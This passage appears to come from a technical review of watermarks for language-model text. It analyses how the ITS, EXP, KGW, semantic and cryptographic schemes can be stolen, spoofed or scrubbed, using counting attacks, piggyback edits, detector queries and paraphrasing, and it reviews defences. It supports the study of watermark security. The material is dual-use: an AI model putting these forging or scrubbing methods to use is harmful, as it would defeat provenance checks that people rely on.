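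With 256 entries, the split would rarely be exactly even. The number of entries favouring "tea" averages 128 with a standard deviation of 8, so its share would typically differ from 50% by about 3 percentage points. An attacker would need to see the phrase roughly 1,000 times for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. Even then, the gap would hardly help them forge the watermark, because the detector looks for the right word at the right entry.

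Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* without testing it. They left EXP out of their counting-attack experiments on the grounds that its 256 built-in keys make stealing impossible. They also write that stealing attacks won't work on rigorously unbiased watermarks. Like Guo and colleagues, they overstate the case, because EXP's protection comes from tying the preference to a position and hiding that position.

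Much of that protection depends on the random start. If every reply began at entry 1, the third token of every reply would use entry 3, and an attacker could sort the samples by position instead of by context.

### Recovering the ITS key

None of the five stealing attacks in Li and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy is designed for a position-keyed sequence, but Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues built one that is in *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (2025). Their adapted attack still estimates a hidden rule from samples, but it replaces the tally of words with a calculation designed for inverse transform sampling.

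Their first version simplifies the problem by dividing the vocabulary into two known groups. At each position, the attacker sees the first group's total probability and which group the model chose. If the first group had a probability of 30% and the model chose the second, the hidden number u must be above 0.3. If the first group had a probability of 70% at the same position in another reply and the model chose that group, u is at most 0.7. More replies narrow the range, and the attacker uses its midpoint as the estimate of u.

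If the hidden numbers and the observed probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the paper's simulated data, the remaining range averages 0.02 after 98 replies. Mixed-integer programming extends the method to replies with different starting places and lets the attacker discard a set number of corrupted samples.

Reynolds and colleagues tested this on OPT-125M, a very small language model, with a 256-entry sequence. Two-group text reached a median p-value below 0.05 at about 20 tokens, whether it was generated with the true key or the estimated one. Shifting the starting place made little difference, but the test shifted it by only two places, and a real reply could start at any of 256. Corrupting 5% of the data raised the required length to more than 45 tokens.

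With a full vocabulary, the attacker has to recover two secrets, the number sequence and the word order. No amount of output can determine them uniquely, because reversing the order and replacing every number u with 1 − u leaves the text unchanged. In the earlier example, u was 0.6 and landed on B. When the order is reversed to C, B, A, u becomes 0.4, C covers 0 to 0.2 and B covers 0.2 to 0.5, so the model still writes B. This works for any probabilities because the two changes together mirror the whole line. A forger doesn't need to know which version the provider holds, because the gaps in the detector's score are also the same.

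A revised version of the study, *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, attacks both secrets and reports successful spoofing on four models with texts of 50 tokens. The number of queries needed is unclear, since the study gives a figure below 100 in one place and tens of thousands in another. Fewer than 100 queries can't reveal the complete word order, because identifying one order of 50,000 tokens takes about 700,000 bits of information. Each output token supplies at most 15.6 bits, so 100 replies of 50 tokens supply at most 78,000. A forger could probably manage with approximate positions for the common words, which would take far less information.

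Both versions treat p < 0.05 as detection, a threshold that one unmarked text in 20 would also pass. The main tests of the counting attack used a stricter threshold, which one in 1,000 would pass. A forgery with a p-value of 0.04 would pass only the looser threshold, so the results are not comparable. The first version also reports median p-values, which show only how well the better half of the forgeries did.

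The attack needs extensive access as well. The two-group method uses the total probability of a whole group of tokens, so it needs the full distribution, but some commercial interfaces have returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The revised version also assumes a detector that returns p-values. Pang and colleagues' experiments show that an attacker with such a detector can forge text without recovering any key.

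The most doubtful assumption is that the sequence restarts identically for every reply. The revised version leaves out the random start in both generation and detection. Kuditipudi and colleagues also left it out of their experiments, for reproducibility, but they include it in the scheme they propose for real use. An attacker facing that scheme would first have to work out where in the sequence each reply began. Reynolds and colleagues haven't shown that their method can do this on a real model with 256 possible starts.

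Kuditipudi and colleagues expected the cost of queries to deter attempts to learn the key, but they assumed a key sequence that grows with the number of queries. With a fixed sequence of 256 entries, 1,000 replies of 200 tokens use each entry about 780 times, so the replies contain plenty of information about the key if an attacker can line them up.

### How extra keys help an attacker avoid the watermark

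The random start hinders the ITS attack but makes another possible. Pang and colleagues' attacker sends the same unfinished text to the watermarked model several times and counts how often each next token appears. Each request begins at a new random entry, and averaging over entries restores the model's ordinary probabilities. The attacker chooses a token from these counts, adds it to the text and repeats.

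On EXP, 13 queries per token brought the p-values close to those of unmarked text, and the resulting text had much lower perplexity than the watermarked output. If the most likely token has a probability of 70%, it makes up a majority of 13 independent draws 94% of the time, so even a small number of queries is a useful guide to which token is most likely.

This attack generates text without the watermark, whereas scrubbing removes the watermark from a finished text. It needs an interface that can continue a partial reply, and it sends 13 requests per token, so a 200-token text takes 2,600 queries. It would fail if the sequence started at the same point for every request, because all 13 requests would return the same token. The attacks on ITS and EXP therefore need opposite conditions, and a provider who changes the starting rule to block one helps the other.

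Providers of green-red schemes face a similar choice if they use several secret keys. The table shows Pang and colleagues' results for KGW on Llama-2-7B, with the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%.

| Number of keys | Forgeries accepted after the counting attack | Texts that avoided detection after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | Not applicable |
| 3 | 13% | 36% |
| More than 7 | Close to 0% | Above 97% |

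Jovanović and colleagues' SelfHash forgeries survived three keys much better. Pang and colleagues attribute the gap to their own attacker's smaller sample, 2.2 million tokens, although the schemes also differed. Extra keys therefore make theft harder without ruling it out. A limit on queries would slow both attacks, and in Pang and colleagues' tests with three keys, giving the attacker fewer tokens significantly reduced the success of stealing.

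### Changing what a marked text says

If a watermark survives editing, an attacker can change what a marked text says without removing the mark. In an attack that Pang and colleagues call piggyback spoofing, the attacker changes the meaning of one genuine reply but keeps most of its words, and so most of the signal. In one of their examples, a KGW-marked passage about Alan Turing scored z = 5.98, and its score was the same after they changed his dates and nationality and replaced his work on chemistry with work on musicology.

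The attack needs no knowledge of the scheme and no stolen rule, only a single query. For Unigram, the expected score after inserting s unrelated tokens into a text of l tokens is

z′ = z√(l / (l + s)).

A 200-token text with z = 5 could therefore take 112 insertions before its expected score fell below 4. KGW's score falls more, because an inserted word also changes the green list for the word after it.

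Pang and colleagues first inserted toxic words at random places. Under KGW, Unigram and EXP, the median text could still pass as watermarked after insertions of more than 20% of its original length. OpenAI's moderation model then gave a median confidence above 0.8 that the text broke the rules, compared with an average of about 0.01 before the insertions.

Random insertions produce odd text, so the researchers also had GPT-4 make small edits that turned true statements into false ones. On KGW-marked text from Llama-2-7B, 94% of the edited texts stayed above the threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92% to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. They report similar results for Unigram and EXP.

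Piggybacking is less flexible than stealing, because the attacker has to start from text the model will produce. But it takes far less effort, and the better a watermark withstands scrubbing, the more of the text an attacker can change without removing it. A digital signature on the exact wording would expose any alteration, but it can't replace the watermark, because even a harmless edit would invalidate it.

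### Attacks through a public detector

An attacker who can query a detector that returns scores doesn't need to steal the watermark's rule. Pang and colleagues describe an attacker who forges watermarked text by writing with another model, having the detector score the three most likely next tokens, and keeping the highest-scoring one. To avoid the watermark, the attacker looks at the five most likely tokens from the watermarked model and favours those with low scores.

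The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The attacks used 1.5 to 3.3 detector queries per token, and a 200-token KGW forgery took about 590 queries.

| Scheme | Avoided detection, Llama-2-7B | Avoided detection, OPT-1.3B | Forgery accepted, Llama-2-7B | Forgery accepted, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Unigram | 96% | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| EXP | 96% | 86% | 85% | 93% |

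The method carries over because it needs only a score that depends on which token is chosen. With half the vocabulary green, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five candidates is red. EXP has no colours, but some candidates still have larger r values than others. Once a forged text's alignment with the sequence is settled, choosing the candidate with the largest of three random r values adds 1.83 on average to the sum of −ln(1 − r), compared with 1 for a token of unmarked text.

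EXP's lower forgery rates are not good evidence that it is safer. The EXP texts had at most 70 tokens, compared with 200 for the other watermarks, because EXP's detector is slow. Its threshold of p < 0.05 also allowed a false positive rate about 1,600 times as high as the z threshold of 4 used for KGW and Unigram. Pang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the short texts, which make forgery harder, from that of the lenient threshold, which makes it easier.

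Text quality also differed. When the attacker avoided the KGW watermark on Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 6.17, close to the 6.28 of ordinary watermarked text. EXP output had higher perplexity, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the scheme's deterministic choice of words.

### Adding noise to the detector's answers

Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the detector's score so that an attacker can't tell which of two candidate tokens is better. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. In a 200-token KGW text with h = 1 and half the vocabulary green, replacing one token changes z by at most 0.28, so a fairly small amount of noise can hide the change. The detector computes the noise from the text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same score and an attacker can't average the noise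 away by repeating a query.

For KGW on Llama-2-7B, the noise cut the forgery success rate from 98% to 0% and lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. Across all three schemes and both models, it reduced the forgery success rate to about 20% or less.

The noise may weaken a strict detector more than the small loss of accuracy suggests. At the chosen setting, its standard deviation appears to be about 1.1 on the z scale. In that case, the share of unmarked texts scoring above 4 would rise from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1,000. A platform scanning millions of documents would have to raise its threshold and would then miss more marked text.

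The defence is also weaker against an attacker who wants to avoid the watermark. Noisy answers make the attacker's choices among plausible tokens closer to random, which itself weakens the signal. Forgers could adapt by replacing several tokens at once. Pang and colleagues point out that this would produce a change large enough to show through the noise, though it would take many more queries. An attacker might also average the scores of many slightly different versions of a text, since each version gets its own noise. The experiments tested only the original attack, so the 0% figure doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. Pang and colleagues recommend combining the defence with query limits, identity checks and monitoring for suspicious use.

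## Watermarks carried by sentence meaning

All the schemes discussed so far mark exact tokens, so replacing a word with a synonym removes part of the signal. "Semantic" watermarks instead tie the signal to meaning, which a good paraphrase should preserve. Researchers use that label for two designs. Some schemes still favour individual tokens but use meaning to choose which ones. Others don't favour particular tokens, and accept or reject whole sentences based on their meaning.

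Both designs rely on an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

### Favouring tokens by meaning

SIR embeds the preceding text, whereas KGW hashes the preceding tokens. A small neural network then turns the embedding into an adjustment for every token's logit. Schäfer and colleagues explain that training makes the network produce similar adjustments for similar contexts, so rewording an earlier passage barely changes which words the watermark favours next. However, a synonym for the marked word itself may still get a very different adjustment. A later version, X-SIR, addresses this by grouping similar tokens into clusters and giving every token in a cluster the same adjustment.

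Schäfer and colleagues' own scheme, dual-embedding watermarking (DEW), embeds both the context and each candidate token. Two secret matrices scramble the vectors, and the adjustment depends on how well the scrambled vectors line up:

b = λ tanh(γ√n · s).

Here s is the cosine similarity of the scrambled vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), n is their length, λ caps the adjustment and γ controls how quickly it approaches the cap. For unrelated vectors, √n · s is typically about 1 in size. With λ = 2 and γ = 0.5, √n · s = 1 adds 0.92 to the token's logit, which multiplies its weight by 2.5.

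*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts the vocabulary into clusters of similar meaning, four by default. The key and the clusters of the preceding tokens seed a random draw that usually selects the next token's cluster, and the model then picks a token from it. A synonym often belongs to the same cluster as the word it replaces, so the swap often leaves the signal intact. The scheme is unbiased, but its detector needs a second language model to approximate the original probabilities.

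### Accepting and rejecting whole sentences

SemStamp works on sentences. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the space of sentence vectors into regions with random flat boundaries (hyperplanes). Three boundaries make eight regions.
2. Embed the previous sentence and find its region.
3. Use the key and that region's number to choose which regions are valid for the next sentence. In their tests, two of the eight were valid.
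4. Draw candidate sentences from the model until one lands in a valid region, not too close to a boundary. If none does within a set number of tries, keep the last one anyway.

Suppose the sentence "The ferry never arrived" falls in region 5, and the key makes regions 2 and 7 valid after region 5.

| Candidate for the next sentence | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers slept in the terminal. | 4 | Rejected |
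| The company offered refunds. | 1 | Rejected |
| A storm had damaged the pier. | 7 | Accepted |

If an editor later writes "High winds had wrecked the pier", the new sentence should still fall in region 7.

The detector splits the text into sentences, embeds them and counts how many fall in valid regions. It then calculates z with KGW's formula, using sentences instead of tokens. If all 12 scored sentences in a text are valid, compared with 3 expected by chance, z is 6. Diaa and colleagues' threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 2.84, so at least 8 of the 12 sentences must be valid for the detector to flag the text. An attacker who moves five of them out of valid regions leaves seven, too few for detection.

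Sampling whole sentences is slow. In Schäfer and colleagues' tests, k-SemStamp, which defines its regions around clusters of similar sentences, took 57 seconds to write about 200 tokens, compared with 4 seconds for the model without a watermark.

SimMark uses a similarity interval instead of regions. According to *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (Hwang, Park and Ok, 2026), SimMark redraws each sentence until its cosine similarity to the previous one falls within a set interval, such as 0.68 to 0.76.

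PMark draws a pool of candidate sentences, 64 in Diaa and colleagues' tests, and ranks them along a secret direction in the vector space. A secret bit for that position in the text determines whether PMark keeps the upper or lower half. PMark repeats this with three more directions, then picks one of the four remaining candidates at random. Each bit is equally likely to favour either half, so the scheme is unbiased over all keys. The detector has to draw fresh candidates from the model to estimate where each halfway point lay.

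### What is left to steal

Sentence-level schemes remove the usual targets of green-list attacks. Colour testing and integer programming try to classify tokens as green or red, but in these schemes the same word can appear in both accepted and rejected sentences. De-Mark has no token boost to estimate. The counting attack might detect that some words are more common in certain regions, but SemStamp's valid regions change from sentence to sentence, which would weaken that signal.

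However, the rule is still fixed, which the counting attack relies on. In the example, regions 2 and 7 are valid every time a sentence falls in region 5. The rule is a table of 8 × 8 = 64 yes-or-no entries, compared with 2.5 billion for KGW with h = 1 and 50,000 tokens. A thousand replies with 12 scored sentences each would contain every valid pair of regions about 750 times if the pairs were equally common. An attacker who knew the regions could therefore learn the rule from a modest sample.

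SemStamp's protection against stealing comes mainly from hiding the regions. Diaa and colleagues treat the exact embedding model and the boundaries as part of the secret key. *SemStamp* (2023) suggests adding boundaries to make reverse engineering harder, though this may make the watermark less robust. The chance that a random boundary separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If a paraphrase turns a sentence's vector by 20 degrees, the vector has a 70% chance of staying on the same side of all boundaries when there are three, but only a 55% chance when there are five. Rejecting sentences close to a boundary improves these odds.

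SimMark may be easier to learn, because its interval is defined by only two numbers. An attacker with a similar embedding model could look for a range where similarities between neighbouring sentences are unusually concentrated. PMark's bits depend on position, so an attacker might compare, say, the third sentence of every reply, but would still have to find the secret directions.

No one appears to have published an attempt to steal or spoof SemStamp, k-SemStamp, SimMark or PMark, so their resistance is untested. *δ-STEAL* (2025) includes experiments on SemStamp and SIR, but its attack targets the language model, not the watermark's rule.

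Diaa and colleagues argue that a stolen map of the regions would be less useful for scrubbing than a stolen green list, because an attacker who knew which regions to aim for would still have to write a faithful paraphrase that lands in one. But their results suggest that the map would help considerably. When they gave an attacker the key and the detector, the best setting scrubbed 66% of k-SemStamp texts with acceptable quality, compared with 33% for a similar attack without them. Forging would probably be easier than scrubbing, because an attacker with the map could generate sentences with any model and keep the valid ones, as the provider does.

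A forger might not need the map, because the piggyback attack only edits a genuine reply, although Li and colleagues treat spoofing as usually dependent on stealing. A watermark that survives rewording may also survive a changed date or name, but no one appears to have measured this on sentence-level schemes. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) tries to prevent such forgeries with a green list derived from the meaning of the whole text. The list is trained to be sensitive to edits that distort the meaning but not to faithful paraphrases, and the paper reports much better resistance to spoofing.

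### The counting attack on a semantic token watermark

Schäfer and colleagues ran the counting attack unchanged on DEW, which still favours individual tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted 2.5% of the forgeries, compared with 97% of genuine watermarked texts.

This result is weak evidence of security. The attacker had 400,000 tokens (2,000 replies of 200 tokens each), while Jovanović and colleagues collected up to 24 million. The tally also used contexts of three tokens, with which Li and colleagues could forge almost nothing even against KGW. Schäfer and colleagues say that the result covers only this attack, which was not tailored to DEW.

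An adapted attack could exploit the way DEW responds smoothly to changes in meaning. The two secret matrices affect the result almost entirely through their product, a fixed 3,072 × 768 matrix with about 2.4 million entries. An attacker with both embedding models could try to estimate that product from all contexts at once, instead of waiting for exact phrases to recur.

PASA could be more vulnerable. With four clusters and a window of three tokens, there are only 4³ = 64 possible contexts, and each always leads to the same secret random value. An attacker who knew the clusters would see every context many times. Ai and He acknowledge that a small window leaves few combinations, but discuss this as a risk to the text's coherence. These weaknesses in DEW and PASA follow from their designs, and no published attack appears to use them.

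### How edits move sentences out of place

SemStamp's detector uses each sentence's region to choose the valid regions for the next sentence, so a match survives reliably only if both sentences stay in their regions. If each stays 80% of the time, both stay 64% of the time. Some of the rest would match by chance, so about 73% of sentences would be valid, and a 12-sentence text would score about 3.8. If each stays only half the time, the score falls to about 1.5, well below the threshold.

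Reordering sentences can remove the watermark without changing a word. If a moved sentence follows one from a different region, the detector checks it against an unrelated set of valid regions, and it passes only 25% of the time. PMark assigns bits by sentence position, so a moved sentence matches each bit half the time, as unmarked text does. KGW with h = 1 would lose almost none of its signal, because only the first token of a moved sentence gets a new predecessor, and the old and new predecessors are usually both full stops.

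Splitting a sentence replaces the vector the watermark placed with two new ones. This can disturb three of SemStamp's checks, one for each fragment and one for the next sentence. Merging two sentences can disturb two checks and leaves the detector with fewer sentences to count.

### Scrubbing one sentence at a time

Early tests of sentence-level schemes mostly kept sentences in their original order. *SemStamp* introduced the bigram paraphrase attack, which generates several paraphrases of a sentence and picks the one that shares the fewest pairs of adjacent words with the original. The attack considerably weakened KGW with h = 1, a token-level watermark, because KGW scores these pairs, but it only slightly weakened SemStamp, which doesn't. The attacks in *PMark* (2025) also worked one sentence at a time.

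*SemStamp* acknowledged that its scheme was not robust to changes between sentences, such as the reordering DIPPER can perform. Diaa and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness with an adaptive attack that rewrites the whole text and favours versions whose sentence vectors are furthest from the original's, according to a public embedding model. The attack needs no key and can reorder, split and merge sentences.

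The table shows the share of texts that each attack scrubbed while keeping at least 90% of the content, as judged by a language model. The false positive rate was 5%. The sentence-by-sentence column gives the strongest of several paraphrasers, including versions with bigram selection.

| Scheme | Missed before any attack | Sentence by sentence | DIPPER | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 7% | 12% | 40% | 48% |
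| k-SemStamp | 3% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| PMark | 3% | 3% | 27% | 46% |
| SAMark | 14% | 16% | 19% | 33% |
| k-SwordStamp | 3% | 3% | 5% | 11% |

Sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing made the detectors miss few more watermarked texts than they already did. Rewriting the whole text was much more effective, except against k-SwordStamp, Diaa and colleagues' modified version of k-SemStamp. k-SwordStamp marks units shorter than a sentence and uses the same valid regions throughout the text, so the order of the units no longer matters. Using the same regions throughout gives it a weakness it shares with Unigram, since an attacker would have only one set to learn. Diaa and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because k-SemStamp's changing sets are also few enough to learn.

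SAMark, a successor to PMark, keeps its secret bits fixed throughout a reply, and its detector infers them from the text. At a 1% false positive rate, Diaa and colleagues detected only 46% of unedited SAMark texts, because ordinary writing on a narrow topic can also score highly, which forces the threshold up. In *SAMark*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) report detecting about 95% on text from the same web collection. The two studies used different language models, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap.

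### Scrubbing the whole text

Huo and colleagues compared sentence-level and token-level schemes after GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased whole texts. The table shows the share of texts from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that were still detected at a 1% false positive rate. In the heavier paraphrases, GPT-4.1-mini also had to avoid the original wording.

| Scheme | Web text, ordinary | Web text, heavier | Book text, ordinary | Book text, heavier |
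|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 78% | 29% | 64% | 34% |
| SynthID-Text | 44% | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| SemStamp | 29% | 17% | 50% | 40% |
| k-SemStamp | 23% | 16% | 62% | 43% |
| PMark | 40% | 49% | 52% | 58% |

Under ordinary paraphrasing, KGW survived at least as well as every sentence-level scheme here. Carrying the watermark in sentence meaning helped mainly when the paraphraser changed more of the vocabulary, and even then only PMark benefited consistently. PMark did slightly better against these heavier paraphrases than against ordinary ones, perhaps because the heavier ones kept more sentences in their original positions.

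Hwang and colleagues tested SimMark with their bias inversion attack, which steers a paraphrasing model away from the less predictable words in the original text. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack removed the watermark from 83% of texts, compared with 54% when the same model paraphrased normally. SimMark doesn't favour particular words, so the gain probably came from more thorough rewriting. They point out that rewriting a whole text can also merge and split sentences. They describe a version that would target sentence similarities directly, but they didn't run it. The unmodified attack left only 4% of PMark texts detectable.

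DIPPER removed the watermark from 5% to 8% of SimMark texts in the same tests, far fewer than expected from Diaa and colleagues' results for other sentence-level schemes. Hwang and colleagues say DIPPER paraphrases each sentence independently, whereas Diaa and colleagues treat it as a whole-text paraphraser. The two teams may have run it differently, so DIPPER's low success rate is not good evidence that SimMark survives whole-text rewriting.

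### Do semantic token watermarks hold up better?

Schäfer and colleagues compared the two designs by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase and translate watermarked texts of about 200 tokens. The table shows detection at a 1% false positive rate, with DEW at the stronger of its two settings (λ = 2.5).

| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | Translated into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEW | 99.9% | 54% | 52% |
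| SIR | 97% | 63% | 21% |
| X-SIR | 92% | 59% | 29% |
| k-SemStamp | 82% | 24% | 0.1% |
| KGW, h = 3 | 99.9% | 20% | 3% |

SIR and DEW survived paraphrasing much better than k-SemStamp, perhaps because their evidence comes from every token instead of a handful of sentences. The researchers set the thresholds on unedited English text, so the false positive rate for German may differ from 1%.

Small edits can damage a sentence watermark too. When Schäfer and colleagues deleted 10% of words at random, detection of k-SemStamp fell to 47%, while detection of SIR stayed at 97%. Such deletions usually damage the meaning and grammar of a sentence, so the sentence's vector can move further than it would under a careful paraphrase.

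An experiment on DEW separated the effects of context meaning and token meaning. At the weaker setting, the full scheme detected 35% of paraphrased texts and 44% of German translations. Shuffling the token vectors, so that only the context's meaning counted, raised detection to 57% after paraphrasing but lowered it to 4% after translation. The shuffled version started with a stronger signal, which may explain its better paraphrasing result. Token meaning seems to matter mostly for translation, where nearly every word changes.

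Ai and He tested PASA against DIPPER at its strongest reordering setting. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 54% of PASA texts, compared with 31% for KGW, 29% for SIR and 2% for SynthID-Text. SIR did much better in Schäfer and colleagues' DIPPER tests, where detection was at least 67% in every setting, including one that reordered the text more heavily but changed fewer words. The effect of reordering on PASA is also unclear, because Ai and He's table shows detection falling from 59% to 54% as reordering increases, but they report a rise from 56% to 59% in the text.

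PASA has the same trade-off over context size as KGW. When Ai and He replaced half the tokens, increasing the context from three tokens to eight cut detection from 72% to 15%.

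## Watermarks with cryptographic guarantees

The watermarks discussed so far all leave some regularity in the model's output, such as a favoured word after a given phrase or a favoured region of meaning. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) set out to hide that regularity from anyone without the key.

### What undetectability rules out

Their definition describes a test in which an observer can query the original model and a second model, which is either the original again or a watermarked version. The observer can send as many prompts as time allows and choose each one after seeing the earlier replies. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient observer can identify which version the second model is with noticeably better accuracy than random guessing. "Efficient" means that the observer's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the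 security parameter λ, which here is also the key length in bits.

Undetectability is a much stronger requirement than unbiasedness, because the watermark has to stay hidden under one fixed key. The Gumbel scheme would fail this requirement, because it always gives the same reply to a repeated prompt.

Undetectability rules out the counting attack. If an attacker could learn from replies that the watermark made "bank" more common after "river", an observer could use the same count to tell the watermarked model from the unwatermarked one, which contradicts the definition. The same is true of any other statistic that someone could feasibly compute from the outputs, so the presence tests that worked on other unbiased schemes would fail too.

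Wu and colleagues' theorem on key collisions still holds, so the watermark must change the distribution over many replies, but the change is too hard to detect. Christ and colleagues show that an observer with unlimited computing time could detect it by collecting a manageable number of replies and trying every possible key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The guarantee therefore depends on a hardness assumption. Their scheme relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

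### Waiting for enough entropy

The scheme treats text as binary digits, with 17 digits per token for GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. If the next digit has probability p of being 1 under the model, the scheme takes a keyed number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. This is inverse transform sampling with a vocabulary of two, so it is unbiased.

The detector scores a digit as −ln u if it is 1 and −ln(1 − u) if it is 0. The score averages 1 in unmarked text and 1 + 0.69H in marked text, where H is the digit's entropy in bits, which is at most 1.

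The difficulty is to avoid using the same u twice, as schemes keyed to the last few tokens do. Christ and colleagues use a much longer seed:

1. Write the opening of the reply with ordinary random numbers and no watermark.
2. After each digit, add −log₂ of its probability to a running total.
3. When the total reaches λ, use the whole opening as a seed.
4. Compute u for every later digit from the key, the seed and the digit's position.

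With λ = 128, any particular opening has at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of appearing, so two replies will almost never share a seed. A choice among ten equally likely tokens adds 3.3 bits, so 39 such choices are enough to reach 128. If an attacker tells the model to repeat a fixed phrase, the total stays near zero and the watermark never switches on.

Any undetectable scheme has to leave such predictable replies unmarked. There can be at most 1,024 replies with no more than 10 bits of entropy, so if a scheme marked a substantial share of them, an observer could detect the watermark by counting how often each whole reply appeared.

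The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tests every possible endpoint. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each. The opening would take 64 tokens, and the rest would score about 10 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. That is strong evidence of a watermark, but the detector in the formal proof requires λ standard deviations, which is 128 here. A provider could use a far lower threshold and still have very few false positives.

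The long seed makes the watermark fragile, because changing one token in the opening changes every later u. If an editor replaced 5% of tokens at random, a 64-token opening would survive intact only 4% of the time. A second version of the scheme picks a new seed each time enough new entropy accumulates, so it can detect the watermark in an excerpt if at least one seed passage survives unchanged.

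### Codes that tolerate edits

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) removes the need for an intact seed. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover the message after some digits change. That structure is normally easy to see, but a pseudorandom code produces strings, called codewords, that look like random digits to anyone without the decoding key.

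The provider draws a fresh codeword for each reply and uses it in place of the model's random numbers. If a text digit has a 30% chance of being 1, the scheme writes 1 with 60% probability when the codeword digit is 1, and never when it is 0. Codeword digits are 1 half the time, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 30%. If the text digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the scheme copies the codeword digit. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector can look for the code's structure in it directly.

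That structure consists of thousands of secret parity checks. Each check links t positions whose digits add up to an even number, once the detector has removed a fixed random mask. With t = 3, a check might link digits 5, 90 and 212. The encoder also flips some digits at random, so no check holds every time. If a share e of the digits is wrong, the text passes a check with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ.

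For t = 3, this is 76% when e is 10% and 61% when e is 20%, compared with 50% for unmarked text.

The codewords look random if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. LPN is the problem of distinguishing random digits from sums of secret digits, where some of the sums have been flipped. One version of the proof needs a strong form of this assumption. Another needs a weaker form plus the "planted XOR" assumption, which holds that an observer can't detect a short parity relation hidden in otherwise random data. *Black-Box Crypto Is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) rules out building such codes from general cryptographic tools used as black boxes, so designers have little choice but to rely on specific problems like these.

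Deletions are harder to handle than substitutions because they shift every later digit. Christ and Gunn therefore represent each codeword digit by the majority digit in a block of text digits. A few random deletions move the block's edges but usually leave the majority unchanged. Their proof allows random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50% and random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%, if the text is long enough, has enough entropy and doesn't repeat words too often.

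Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed an undetectable scheme that tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, substitutions and deletions, even when an adversary chooses them rather than making them at random. The constants can be tiny, though. In the main theorem for text in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), the scheme tolerates a fraction of edits on the order of α⁷, where α is a parameter, and the detector's running time is λ raised to a power on the order of 1/α⁴. With α = 0.1, and ignoring factors that the theorem leaves unspecified, the tolerated fraction is one in ten million and the exponent is 10,000.

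### Pseudorandom codes on a real model

In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first implementation of Christ and Gunn's text scheme on a real language model. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and generated 1,024 tokens per reply, with 18 binary digits per token.

At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of texts, but the model often mixed languages. Detection improved further at 1.6 and 1.8, where the text was nearly unreadable.

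The cause is that ordinary text is predictable. When a few tokens have most of the probability, most of the 18 digits are settled, and a settled digit matches the codeword only by chance. If each token had 2 bits of free choice, about 16 of its 18 digits would be settled and half of those would be wrong, so e would be about 44%. With t = 3, the original detector requires 59% of the checks to pass, which happens only when e is below about 22%. Even at a temperature of 1.8, which makes text less predictable, e was 20%.

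The detector's threshold is 23 standard deviations above chance, which is stricter than necessary. A threshold of 5 standard deviations would allow e to reach 33%, which might make some texts written at high temperatures detectable. Ordinary text, with e at 44%, would still go undetected because it would pass only 50.07% of the checks. The model's own predictability already causes more errors than the code can correct, so the experiment gives no useful figure for how much editing the watermark tolerates.

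Other implemented schemes aren't necessarily proven undetectable. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) report good robustness and efficiency for their practical scheme on LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, but they prove undetectability only for a separate theoretical construction.

### Broken keys and broken assumptions

Wang and colleagues also devised three attacks on pseudorandom codes. All three use the public encoding key, which Christ and Gunn included in their design so that anyone could create codewords but only the provider could recognise them. A provider could block the attacks in this form by keeping the encoding key secret.

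The table shows the estimated number of operations for a codeword of 131,072 digits, enough for a text of 4,096 tokens at 32 digits each. Cryptographers often aim for at least 2¹²⁸ operations.

| Attack | Goal | Cost at t = 3 | Cost at t = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret parity checks | Detect the watermark | 2²¹ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Find identical rows in the key | Detect the watermark | 2²³ | 2⁹⁴ |
| Recover the encoder's noise | Remove the watermark | 2⁷² | 2⁷³ |

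The first attack exploits a small t. On the nearly unreadable DeepSeek texts, it recovered some checks from every key. Those checks identified 61% of marked texts at t = 3 and 98% at t = 4, with no false positives. The lower detection rate is partly due to the attack's 60% threshold, which is barely below the 61% of checks that should pass when e is 20%.

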